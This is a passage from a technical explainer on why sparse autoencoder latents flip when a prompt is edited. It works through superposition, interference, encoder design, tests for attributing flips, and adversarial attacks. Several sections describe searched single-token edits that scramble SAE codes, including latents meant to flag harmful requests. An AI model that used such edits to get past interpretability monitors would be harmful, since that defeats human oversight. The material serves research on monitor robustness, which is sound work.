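# Why sparse autoencoder latents flip: feature interference in the model or the autoencoder's one-pass encoder

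## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and latent flips

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each input it produces a long list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Researchers label each latent by looking at the inputs that switch it on, and they would like to use the labels to monitor what a model is doing. One obstacle is that changing a single token of a prompt can switch latents on or off while the language model's own activity barely changes, as Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A better SAE may fix this if the fault is in the SAE, but it may do little if the fault is in how the language model stores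 its concepts.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token position, called the activation h. The dimension d of h, which is the number of entries it has, is typically in the hundreds or thousands. SAE researchers most often take h from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

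Single entries of h seldom correspond to anything a person could name, since the same entry tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature, in this usage, is a property that the model itself represents, and the working assumption is that each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ, so that an activation is a weighted sum:

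h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, which is zero when the feature is absent. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran an image model on pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the activation for the combined one. The same was true for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels.

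The assumption does not hold everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several kinds of representation that do not fit single directions and treats the linear picture as a useful approximation. SAEs still depend on the linear assumption.

### Storing more features than dimensions

If all the feature directions were at right angles to each other and of unit length, recovering a feature would be easy: the inner product of h with wᵢ would equal xᵢ exactly. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, and a language model presumably has use for far more concepts than that. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap. The readout of feature i then becomes

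h·wᵢ = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} xⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)

and the sum on the right is interference, the contribution that other active features make to the readout of feature i.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks adopt this arrangement when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

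The pentagon is small enough to work through. Number the directions 1 to 5 around the circle and give them unit length. Neighbours sit 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31; directions two steps apart have an inner product of −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, the five readouts are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

and a simple filter that discards small and negative values recovers the truth. Two features at once can defeat any filter. If features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 1, so the activation is identical to the one that feature 1 alone would produce at strength 0.62.

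Sparsity makes such collisions rare enough to tolerate. If each of the five features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 8% of inputs. If each were present in half of inputs, that would rise to about 81%.

High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where an average of 34 features are active at once. A typical feature's inner product with its closest neighbour is only about 0.15 in absolute value. The two researchers estimate that a model the size of Google's Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded with a billion features.

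Nobody has established that large language models use superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce entries that respond to unrelated concepts, but such entries can also arise when there are no more features than dimensions. Methods like SAEs can also find interpretable directions without superposition. Explanations of unstable latents that assume crowded features therefore rest on a premise that has been demonstrated directly in toy networks but has only indirect support in large ones.

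### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The code has one entry per latent, and its support is the set of nonzero latents. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space called an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few atoms, just as the model is thought to compose h from a few features.

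An SAE has many more latents than its input has dimensions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with between about 16,000 and one million latents, trained so that roughly 10 to 150 are active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the model is thought to represent. The distinction matters because nothing in the training guarantees that the two match.

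The expression inside the brackets, a = W_enc h + b_enc, gives the pre-activations, one score per latent. Each score is an inner product with h plus a constant. Both Gao and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues start training with the encoder's weights equal to the decoder's, so a latent's initial score, ignoring biases, is the inner product of h with its atom. This is the same readout calculated earlier, including the interference. The two sets of weights can diverge during training, and the encoder can learn to compensate for some of the overlap between atoms. But this kind of encoder is called one-pass because it still computes only a single linear step followed by σ.

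Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ||h − ĥ||² + λ S(z)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the codes sparser usually reduces accuracy. For S, early SAEs used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It is easy to optimise, but it also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. The L0 norm counts the active latents.

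Three choices of σ dominate the literature.

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero: zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ).
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ > 0: zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores: zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ is among the k largest entries of a, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The pentagon shows why researchers moved beyond ReLU. Suppose an SAE has five atoms that match the five feature directions exactly, and an encoder that takes inner products with them. With feature 1 alone active at strength 1, the rules give these codes:

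| Rule | Code |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) |
| ReLU, bias of −0.35 | (0.65, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.35 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

With plain ReLU, two latents activate even though their features are absent. A negative bias turns them off but also understates the feature that is present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU to address this problem. It sets a latent to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves its value unchanged. TopK also selects which latents are active without changing their values.

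The rules also differ in how training controls sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the L0 count directly. A tiny shift in a threshold usually doesn't change which latents are active on a single input, so the gradient there is zero, and they estimate the gradient of the average loss over many inputs. Gao and colleagues need no penalty because k fixes the number of active latents. An SAE with JumpReLU can therefore use more latents on some activations than on others, while one with TopK uses k for every activation.

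### Sparse coding, the problem behind the encoder

Given a dictionary D (the matrix W_dec, leaving the bias aside), one can ask directly for the best sparse code of a particular activation:

minimise over z: ||h − Dz||² + λ||z||₁

Sparse inference is the task of finding this code separately for each h, and sparse coding also includes learning the dictionary. Sparse coding grew out of neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s, many years before SAEs. Its classical algorithms, such as matching pursuit, solve the inference problem anew for every input.

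What the objective adds to a list of inner products is a comparison between whole codes. Take the pentagon again, with feature 1 active at strength 1 and λ = 0.1. The code that ReLU produced without a bias, (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31), overshoots the activation and also pays a penalty for two extra latents, for a total cost of about 0.20. The best code is (0.95, 0, 0, 0, 0), at a cost of just under 0.10. The neighbours get exactly zero, because latent 1 already accounts for nearly all of the activation and what is left over is too small to pay for another latent. (The 0.95 in place of 1 is the L1 penalty pushing the value down.)

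Solving such a problem for every token of a large corpus takes a lot of compute. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) defines an SAE as an amortized version of sparse coding. Training fits one encoder on the whole data set, and that encoder then maps any activation to a code in a single pass. The encoder can return a worse code than the minimisation would.

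### What a flip is

A latent flips between two inputs if it is active on one and inactive on the other. For latent i and codes z and z′, Li and colleagues count a flip when exactly one of zᵢ and z′ᵢ is greater than zero. A change from 0.4 to 0 is therefore a flip, while a larger change from 0.4 to 4 is not, because the latent stays active.

For example, suppose that in the pentagon with JumpReLU thresholds of 0.35, feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.05. The score of latent 2 is 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36, just over the threshold, so the latent is active. If feature 2 weakens to 0.04, the activation moves by about one per cent of its length, but the score falls to just under 0.35 and latent 2 drops from 0.36 to zero.

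This kind of fragility is separate from error. In the table above, ReLU without a bias wrongly activates two latents whose features are absent, but the code is stable. Both latents score 0.31, far enough above zero that a slight change in the activation won't turn them off. The JumpReLU code for the faint feature is fragile, and it is also inaccurate when latent 2 is on, because it gives a strength of 0.36 to a feature present at 0.05.

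The example suggests four main possible causes of flips in real SAEs. The first is interference in the model, since most of latent 2's score came from feature 1, whose direction overlaps with that of feature 2. The second is the encoder, which scores latent 2 without first subtracting what latent 1 accounts for. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code even where recovery is possible. The third is the activation rule, which can switch a latent off when its score drops only slightly. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), noise pushed so many JumpReLU scores below their thresholds that an SAE with a target of 256 active latents ended up with 122. The fourth is the dictionary, since a real SAE's atoms may not match the model's features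 as they do in the pentagon example. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that replacing the encoder with an iterative method while keeping the SAE's dictionary did not meaningfully improve the recovery of known features.

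## What it takes to attribute a flip to a source

Counting flips is not enough to tell these four causes apart. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for example, a language model writes ten new texts similar to those that activate a latent, and the latent's score is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. A low score could come from any of the four causes, or the latent could be working properly and the new texts could lack what it detects. Finding the cause of a flip requires changing one part of the system while holding the rest fixed, then checking whether the flip still happens.

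Let h and h′ be the activations before and after an edit to the prompt, and let D be a dictionary. Let the inference rule R be any procedure that turns an activation into a code over the atoms of D. In an ordinary SAE, R is the encoder, and in sparse coding it is the minimisation described earlier. Latent i flips if it is active in only one of R(h) and R(h′). The language model determines h and h′, while the SAE determines D and R. Attributing a flip to one of these means claiming that the flip would not have happened if that one had been different.

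In the pentagon, suppose the atoms match the features exactly, the JumpReLU thresholds are all 0.35, and only feature 1 is active. If its strength rises from 1.12 to 1.14, the scores of latents 2 and 5, on either side of latent 1, rise from 0.346 to 0.352. Both latents switch on, although features 2 and 5 are absent throughout.

### Four tests

Three of the tests swap out a part of the SAE.

| Test | What changes | If the flips stop | If the flips continue |
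|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-dictionary swap | The inference method, with D fixed | The one-pass encoder was necessary for them | A better search over the same atoms does not help |
| Rule swap | The activation rule, with the encoder's scores fixed | The threshold or cutoff was necessary for them | The scores moved too far for the choice of rule to matter |
| Dictionary swap | D, with the inference method fixed | The learned atoms were necessary for them | The cause lies in the activations or the inference method |

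The fourth test, patching, leaves the SAE alone and checks whether the language model's later computation changed.

In the pentagon example, a frozen-dictionary swap removes the flip, because with λ = 0.1 the best sparse code has only latent 1 active at either strength. But one pair of activations can mislead. In the earlier case, where feature 1 stays at strength 1 and a faint feature 2 weakens, the JumpReLU encoder drops latent 2 once feature 2 falls below about 0.041, and the best sparse code drops it below about 0.038. A fall from 0.05 to 0.04 therefore flips the latent only under the encoder, while a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 flips it only under sparse inference. The swap only moves the threshold slightly in this case, so a fair test has to count flips over many pairs.

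It also has to hold sparsity constant, since a method that uses more latents will have a different set of borderline cases. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaced the encoder of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with an iterative method and matched the number of active latents on each example. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%. This result is about error, so it doesn't show whether the codes for h and h′ would agree more often.

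Changing the activation rule can remove a flip without improving the code. In the pentagon example, TopK with k = 1 correctly keeps only latent 1 at both strengths. ReLU with no bias also removes the flip, but only by wrongly leaving latents 2 and 5 on, so the error rate has to be reported with the flip rate. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that because TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on, a new one can turn on only if another turns off. An edit that adds content can therefore switch off latents whose features are still present.

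The cleanest rule swap applies different rules to the same scores, but researchers more often train a new SAE for each setting, which also changes the dictionary. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary widths and three values of k, then measured how often rarely active latents stayed on when the text was paraphrased. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the averages for the three widths were all between 57.0% and 58.9%. This is good evidence that k matters more than width over the range tested, but weaker evidence about the cutoff itself, because an SAE trained with a larger k also learns different atoms. Huang and colleagues also distinguish latents that competitors outranked from latents whose own scores fell to zero or below, which helps isolate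 the cutoff because the distinction can be made within a single SAE.

The dictionary swap is the hardest of the three to interpret. In artificial data one can substitute the true features, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* does. With a real language model the usual substitute is a second SAE trained from a different random start, and a latent in the first SAE may have no counterpart in the second. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK SAEs with k = 40 on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, varying only the random seed. When they paired the atoms of any two SAEs by direction, the pairs were fairly similar, with a mean cosine of 0.81. Yet when both SAEs read identical activations, only about 40% of the latents active in either were active in both, or roughly 23 shared latents out of 40. Many latents therefore "flip" between two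 SAEs without any edit, and the effect of a dictionary swap has to exceed that baseline.

Better matching may not solve this. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two atoms and the similarity of their activation patterns can vary independently, even when reconstruction is exact. Keeping only the latents that match would also bias the sample. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that were unstable across seeds were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Huang and colleagues found that rare latents are also the most likely to drop out under paraphrase, so a test restricted to well-matched latents would probably miss many of the flips.

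Patching runs the language model on the original prompt but replaces h with h′ at the chosen layer and position before the remaining layers run. If activations in those layers or the output change, the model used the difference between h and h′, and the flip may accurately reflect that difference. If nothing changes, this does not establish that h and h′ were effectively the same or that the flip was spurious.

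A patch with no downstream effect does not show that h was unchanged. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six language models and measured the effect near the end. Small rotations had little effect. The models also tolerated larger rotations towards a mixture of two candidate feature directions than towards either direction alone, as one would expect if later layers suppress interference while letting features through. Since a real displacement of h can disappear downstream, patching shows only whether a change affects later computation, and a separate measurement is needed to establish whether h changed.

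Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a simpler stand-in for later computation. They train a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognise unsafe prompts, then freeze it. Each latent's contribution to a change in the classifier's score is then exactly its weight times the change in its (rescaled) value. But because the classifier's input is the SAE latents, this method cannot show whether the language model's own later computation changed.

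### Why the causes need not add up

One might hope to run these tests and report, say, that 60% of flips come from the encoder and 40% from interference. The pentagon shows why that can fail. Suppose the five features had five dimensions to themselves, so that their directions were at right angles. Latent 2 would then score zero however strong feature 1 became. Combining this with the frozen-dictionary swap gives four cases:

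| | One-pass encoder with JumpReLU | Best sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Latent 2 flips | No flip |
| Directions at right angles | No flip | No flip |

Removing the overlap eliminates the flip entirely, and so does replacing the encoder. Each is fully responsible by the counterfactual standard, so their shares sum to 200%. (The rule swap to TopK also eliminates it, which makes 300%.)

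This is more than a quirk of the example, because a one-pass encoder goes wrong largely through overlap. If the atoms are at right angles and have unit length, the sparse coding objective splits into a separate problem for each latent. Requiring values to be non-negative, as SAEs do, the solution is

zᵢ = max(0, h·dᵢ − λ/2)

where dᵢ is the atom of latent i. This is exactly a ReLU encoder whose weights equal the atoms and whose biases are all −λ/2. Mencattini and colleagues call the cost of using a trained encoder in place of the best sparse code the amortization gap, and note that it is zero only when the encoder is able to return that code. Here it is able to. Once the atoms overlap, the objective contains terms of the form zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), so the best value for one latent depends on which others are active. A single linear step followed by σ cannot in general work that out.

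How much harm overlap does also depends on the method used to read the activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an estimate for a model with a million features, 100 of them active at once. A suitable nonlinear method could recover the features from about 920 dimensions, whereas a purely linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear readout. An SAE encoder is not purely linear, so neither figure applies to it directly.

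Researchers can fill in only the top row of the table with a trained language model, because they can replace the encoder but cannot make the model's features orthogonal. A successful frozen-dictionary swap would therefore show that the encoder was necessary for the flips, but not that interference played no part. Researchers can fill in the whole table only with artificial data, where they choose the feature directions.

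### Changing one token

Li and colleagues were among the first to try to separate instability in the SAE from instability in the language model. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs and Meta's Llama 3 8B with TopK SAEs. For each combination of model, SAE and data set, they took 200 pairs of unrelated short texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and gave the SAE the activation at the final position. This position comes after the edited word, so the edit can affect the SAE's input only through the language model's processing.

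Each edit replaced one token of a text or added one at the end. An automated search looked for the token that would move the SAE's code furthest from the original or closest to the code of an unrelated text. The main measure was overlap, the share of the k most active latents that two codes have in common.

The edits reduced overlap with the original to roughly 20 to 30% and, in the best cases, nearly doubled overlap with the unrelated text. Li and colleagues also picked five individual latents per text and tried to flip each one. They succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activation values, probably because many of those never activate on any input.

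An overlap of 20 to 30% is very low. The experiment admitted only pairs of unrelated texts that started below 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B), so after a single edit, a text's code resembled its original about as little as it resembled the code of a text on another subject. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, the latents active for both a sentence and its paraphrase made up 63% of those active for either, compared with 13% for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If the two codes have equally many active latents, these figures correspond to overlaps of about 77% and 23% on the measure used by Li and colleagues. The models and SAEs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the searched-for edits seem to change the code about as much as switching both the language and the subject.

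Ordinary edits change the latents less. As a control, Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Overlap with the original stayed between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the selected latents flipped.

Those zeros are less reassuring than they look. For edits of this kind, the selected latents were the most active ones when the aim was to switch a latent off, and the least active ones when it was to switch a latent on. These are the latents least likely to be near a threshold. Meanwhile about 30% of the list of top latents changed, so there was plenty of turnover lower down. (Not all of that turnover need consist of flips. The unrelated text sets the value of k, so a JumpReLU latent can drop out of the top k while remaining active.)

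Bolik and colleagues found similar turnover with an even milder edit. They compared the latents active on a noun, such as "shovel", before and after adding compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, 20 to 60% of the original latents switched off, and more switched off as they added more adjectives. They judged interference alone unlikely to explain so many losses.

### Whether the activation stayed still

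These results point to the SAE only if its input activation was nearly the same before and after the edit. To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to the activation. Each probe detected one broad concept: whether a request was harmful, a headline was about business, a review was positive, or a sentence concerned the arts. All the probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the rate at which they missed the concept rose slightly, by 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, at most 1.5 for Gemma 2 9B, and at most 2.3 for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues concluded that the edits do not substantially alter the model's internal representations, which would make the SAE the source of the flips.

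The probes do support the narrower claim that information about the broad concept was still in the activation, and easy to read, even though most of the top latents had changed. This is a concern for anyone relying on those latents to detect harmful requests, whatever caused the change.

But a probe for one concept cannot show that h stayed still. It computes u·h plus a constant for a single direction u, so it cannot detect movement at right angles to u. In the pentagon, let feature 1 and u both point along the horizontal axis. If the activation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), u·h is 1 both times, although the activation has moved a distance equal to its original length. The score of latent 2 rises from 0.31 to 1.26, which is correct because the new activation is feature 2 at strength 1.05 plus feature 1 at 0.68. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can move in many more directions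 that the probe cannot detect. The miss rate is also a coarse measure, because the probe's score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold between yes and no.

There are reasons to think that h did move. The search judged candidate tokens by their effect on the SAE, with no penalty for displacing the activation. And some displacement follows from the flips themselves. If eᵢ is the row of W_enc that belongs to latent i, an edit changes that latent's score by eᵢ·(h′ − h). A JumpReLU latent whose score lies mᵢ above its threshold (its active margin) can switch off only if the score falls by at least mᵢ, which requires

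||h′ − h|| ≥ mᵢ / ||eᵢ||

Strongly active latents tend to have large margins, and the edits switched off many of them. Whether switching them off requires a large change in h, relative to the size of h, depends on the margins and encoder weights. Li and colleagues also found that edits aimed at disrupting the original code became more effective in deeper layers. They attributed this trend to the language model rather than the SAE, explaining that "minor input perturbations can lead to disproportionate changes in model activations". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the activations barely changed.

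The new token may also carry real meaning. The experiment assumes that a small change in the text makes a small change in its concepts, which is reasonable for synonyms, but the search was not limited to synonyms. One edit turned the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", and overlap fell to 24%. UITableView is a component of Apple's programming tools, so it would be reasonable for a model about to state the headline's topic to represent software, and an accurate SAE should show it. Another edit changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", and overlap with a sports headline rose from 27% to 61%. A probe might still classify both the original and edited headlines as business news, but their content differs.

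Some latents may mostly detect a single word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that responded more strongly to text containing step-by-step reasoning. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. A latent that responds to "wait" behaves consistently if it switches on whenever "wait" appears, so the error is in labelling it "reasoning".

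Results from Mei and Ma support the same conclusion. Across 27 SAEs, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper to a request changed latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did. They then selected latents that changed consistently on some variants. On new variants, these latents moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool of strong responders. Random jitter around a threshold would not be so repeatable, so these latents seem to track something about the context, even if it is irrelevant to the request.

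To argue that the SAE is at fault, we need to know how large h′ − h is for each edited text. We could compare it with the length of h, but the typical distance between the activations of unrelated texts is a better reference. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports that two real activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small are 81.59 apart on average. An edit that moved h by 4 would be minor by comparison, and a code that lost most of its latents as a result would be seriously fragile. If an edit moved h by 60, which is most of the average distance between unrelated activations, a very different code would be unsurprising.

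The direction of the displacement matters as well as its size. Adding random displacements of the same length to h and encoding the results would show whether the SAE is unstable in general or only along the directions in which the edit moved the activation. The strongest version of the experiment would repeat the token search but allow only edits that keep ||h′ − h|| below the displacement a synonym causes. If overlap still fell to 20 or 30%, the SAE would be the source of the flips, and swapping its encoder, activation rule and dictionary could begin to show which part caused them.

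## Interference between features in the model

An edit can flip a latent even when the feature it tracks has not changed, because the latent's score also includes interference from other features with overlapping directions. With unit-length directions, the readout of feature i is its own strength xᵢ plus the strength of every other feature times its overlap with wᵢ. If an edit changes the strengths by Δxⱼ, the readout therefore changes by

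Δ(h·wᵢ) = Δxᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Δxⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)

When Δxᵢ is zero, everything left on the right is a change in interference.

Many small terms in that sum can add up to a large false reading. Suppose feature i is absent, and an edit strengthens 40 other features by 0.1 each. If each of their directions has an inner product of 0.1 with wᵢ, each feature contributes 0.01 to the readout. One such contribution is too small to switch on a latent with a threshold of 0.35, but all 40 add up to 0.4, which is enough. If the inner products had random signs, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.01 × √40, or 0.06.

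Ordinary inputs are closer to the random case. Random directions in d dimensions have inner products of around 1/√d in size. With 34 features active at strength 1 in 768 dimensions, the counts used in *SynthSAEBench*, the reading for an absent feature would typically be about √(34/768) ≈ 0.21 in size, either positive or negative. A network can filter out readings of that size with a negative bias. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this defence works only if the total interference stays small, and that an attacker can make it large by choosing changes to the input that all push the reading the same way.

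### Cross-talk, ambiguity and effects on the model's computation

The word "interference" covers three problems with different consequences for flips.

Cross-talk is interference that causes errors in a linear readout but that a better decoder could remove. Suppose two features share a single line and point in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, where the strengths x₁ and x₂ are never negative. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear readout of feature 1 leaves half its variance unexplained, because feature 2 changes h just as much. A ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as max(0, h) and feature 2 as max(0, −h), which is exactly right whenever only one of them is present. If each appears in 1% of inputs, the ReLU readout is exact for 99% of the inputs that contain feature 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey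 of the field, gives the general result that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder still leaves at least half unexplained.

A feature can have its own direction without being readable by an inner product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes these two assumptions, linear representation and linear accessibility, and proves that linear decoders can recover less than decoders in general. The gap widens with the number of active features, k. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k². Sparse optimisation can succeed with a number proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

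A linear readout needs many of its dimensions because it must work for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any fixed set of k active features, a linear readout succeeds with high probability in a number of dimensions proportional to k times the logarithm of the total number of features. Cross-talk can therefore be harmless on nearly all ordinary inputs but still make the readout fail on rare combinations, which are the ones a search for damaging edits tries to find.

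Ambiguity is worse, because no decoder can remove it. Two different sparse codes can produce the same activation. In the pentagon, features 2 and 5 at equal strength are indistinguishable from feature 1 alone, so a decoder that selects the code with fewer active features will return feature 1 even when the other two are present. Two codes can also have the same number of active features. Feature 2 at strength 1 and feature 5 at strength 0.5 give the same activation as feature 1 at 0.31 and feature 2 at 0.5, and h alone does not determine which code is correct. Elhage and colleagues expect this problem when features are less sparse than their arrangement can support. It also limits the language model, since its next layer receives the same h as the SAE, although other token positions may hold information that resolves the ambiguity.

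Finally, interference can change what the model computes, because its later layers also read features through overlapping directions and can use false readings in their calculations. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this in toy networks, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates it in a trained one-layer transformer. The method is to multiply out the transformer's weights into "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one component, such as an input token, on another, such as a possible next token. The transformer has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights. These all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set them independently.

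For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. The effect is usually small because other parts of the model make other tokens much more likely. It is about a thousandth of the effect of the most influential weights from "IN". Most virtual weights have similarly little effect. Removing the least influential 70% raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for language models' prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats.

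This result comes from one very small model, and the effects are averages over ordinary text, so a deliberately chosen input might have a larger effect. Still, it fits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that larger models absorb small disturbances in their activations. If interference does change the later activations, an accurate SAE reading them should show different latents. Such a flip correctly reflects the model's state, even if the text gave no reason for the change.

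Only ambiguity and effects on the model's computation are due entirely to the model. Cross-talk causes a flip only if the decoder also fails to correct for it.

### Attacks on networks with superposition

The most direct evidence that overlap makes networks fragile comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on toy networks that compress a list of feature strengths and reconstruct it. Without superposition, the output for feature 1 depends only on the input for feature 1, but superposition makes it depend on the other inputs too, so an attacker can alter it by changing all of them.

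In the pentagon, the output for feature 1 before the final filter weights the five inputs by (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), a vector of length 1.58. An attacker who can change the input by a total length of B can move that output by up to 1.58B, compared with B if there were no overlap. The square of 1.58 is 2.5, which is also the number of features per dimension. These two numbers are equal whenever the directions are spread evenly through the space, so vulnerability, measured by squared error, should rise with the number of features per dimension.

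Elhage and colleagues found that a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. They calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights, because attacks that follow the gradient often failed when most ReLU outputs were stuck at zero. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other compelling theories.

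Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features were present, and attacked them with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs, with each feature overlapping only one other. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend on how features overlap as well as how many there are.

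Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by adversarially training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This lowered the number of features per dimension, and in the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was half that of the ordinarily trained network. They also studied versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, after adversarial training of different strengths. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

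It is harder to conclude from this that superposition caused the vulnerability. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon features that are easy to disturb, which leaves fewer features to pack together. If so, superposition could fall because the network dropped features that were fragile for some other reason. Elimadi also found that the dropped features carried more interference on average than the ones the network kept, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability it explains.

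Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could check every attack. The input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the right answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, an attack counts as a success only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer.

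They proved that the most efficient way to raise the score of class b over class a is to change the input in proportion to

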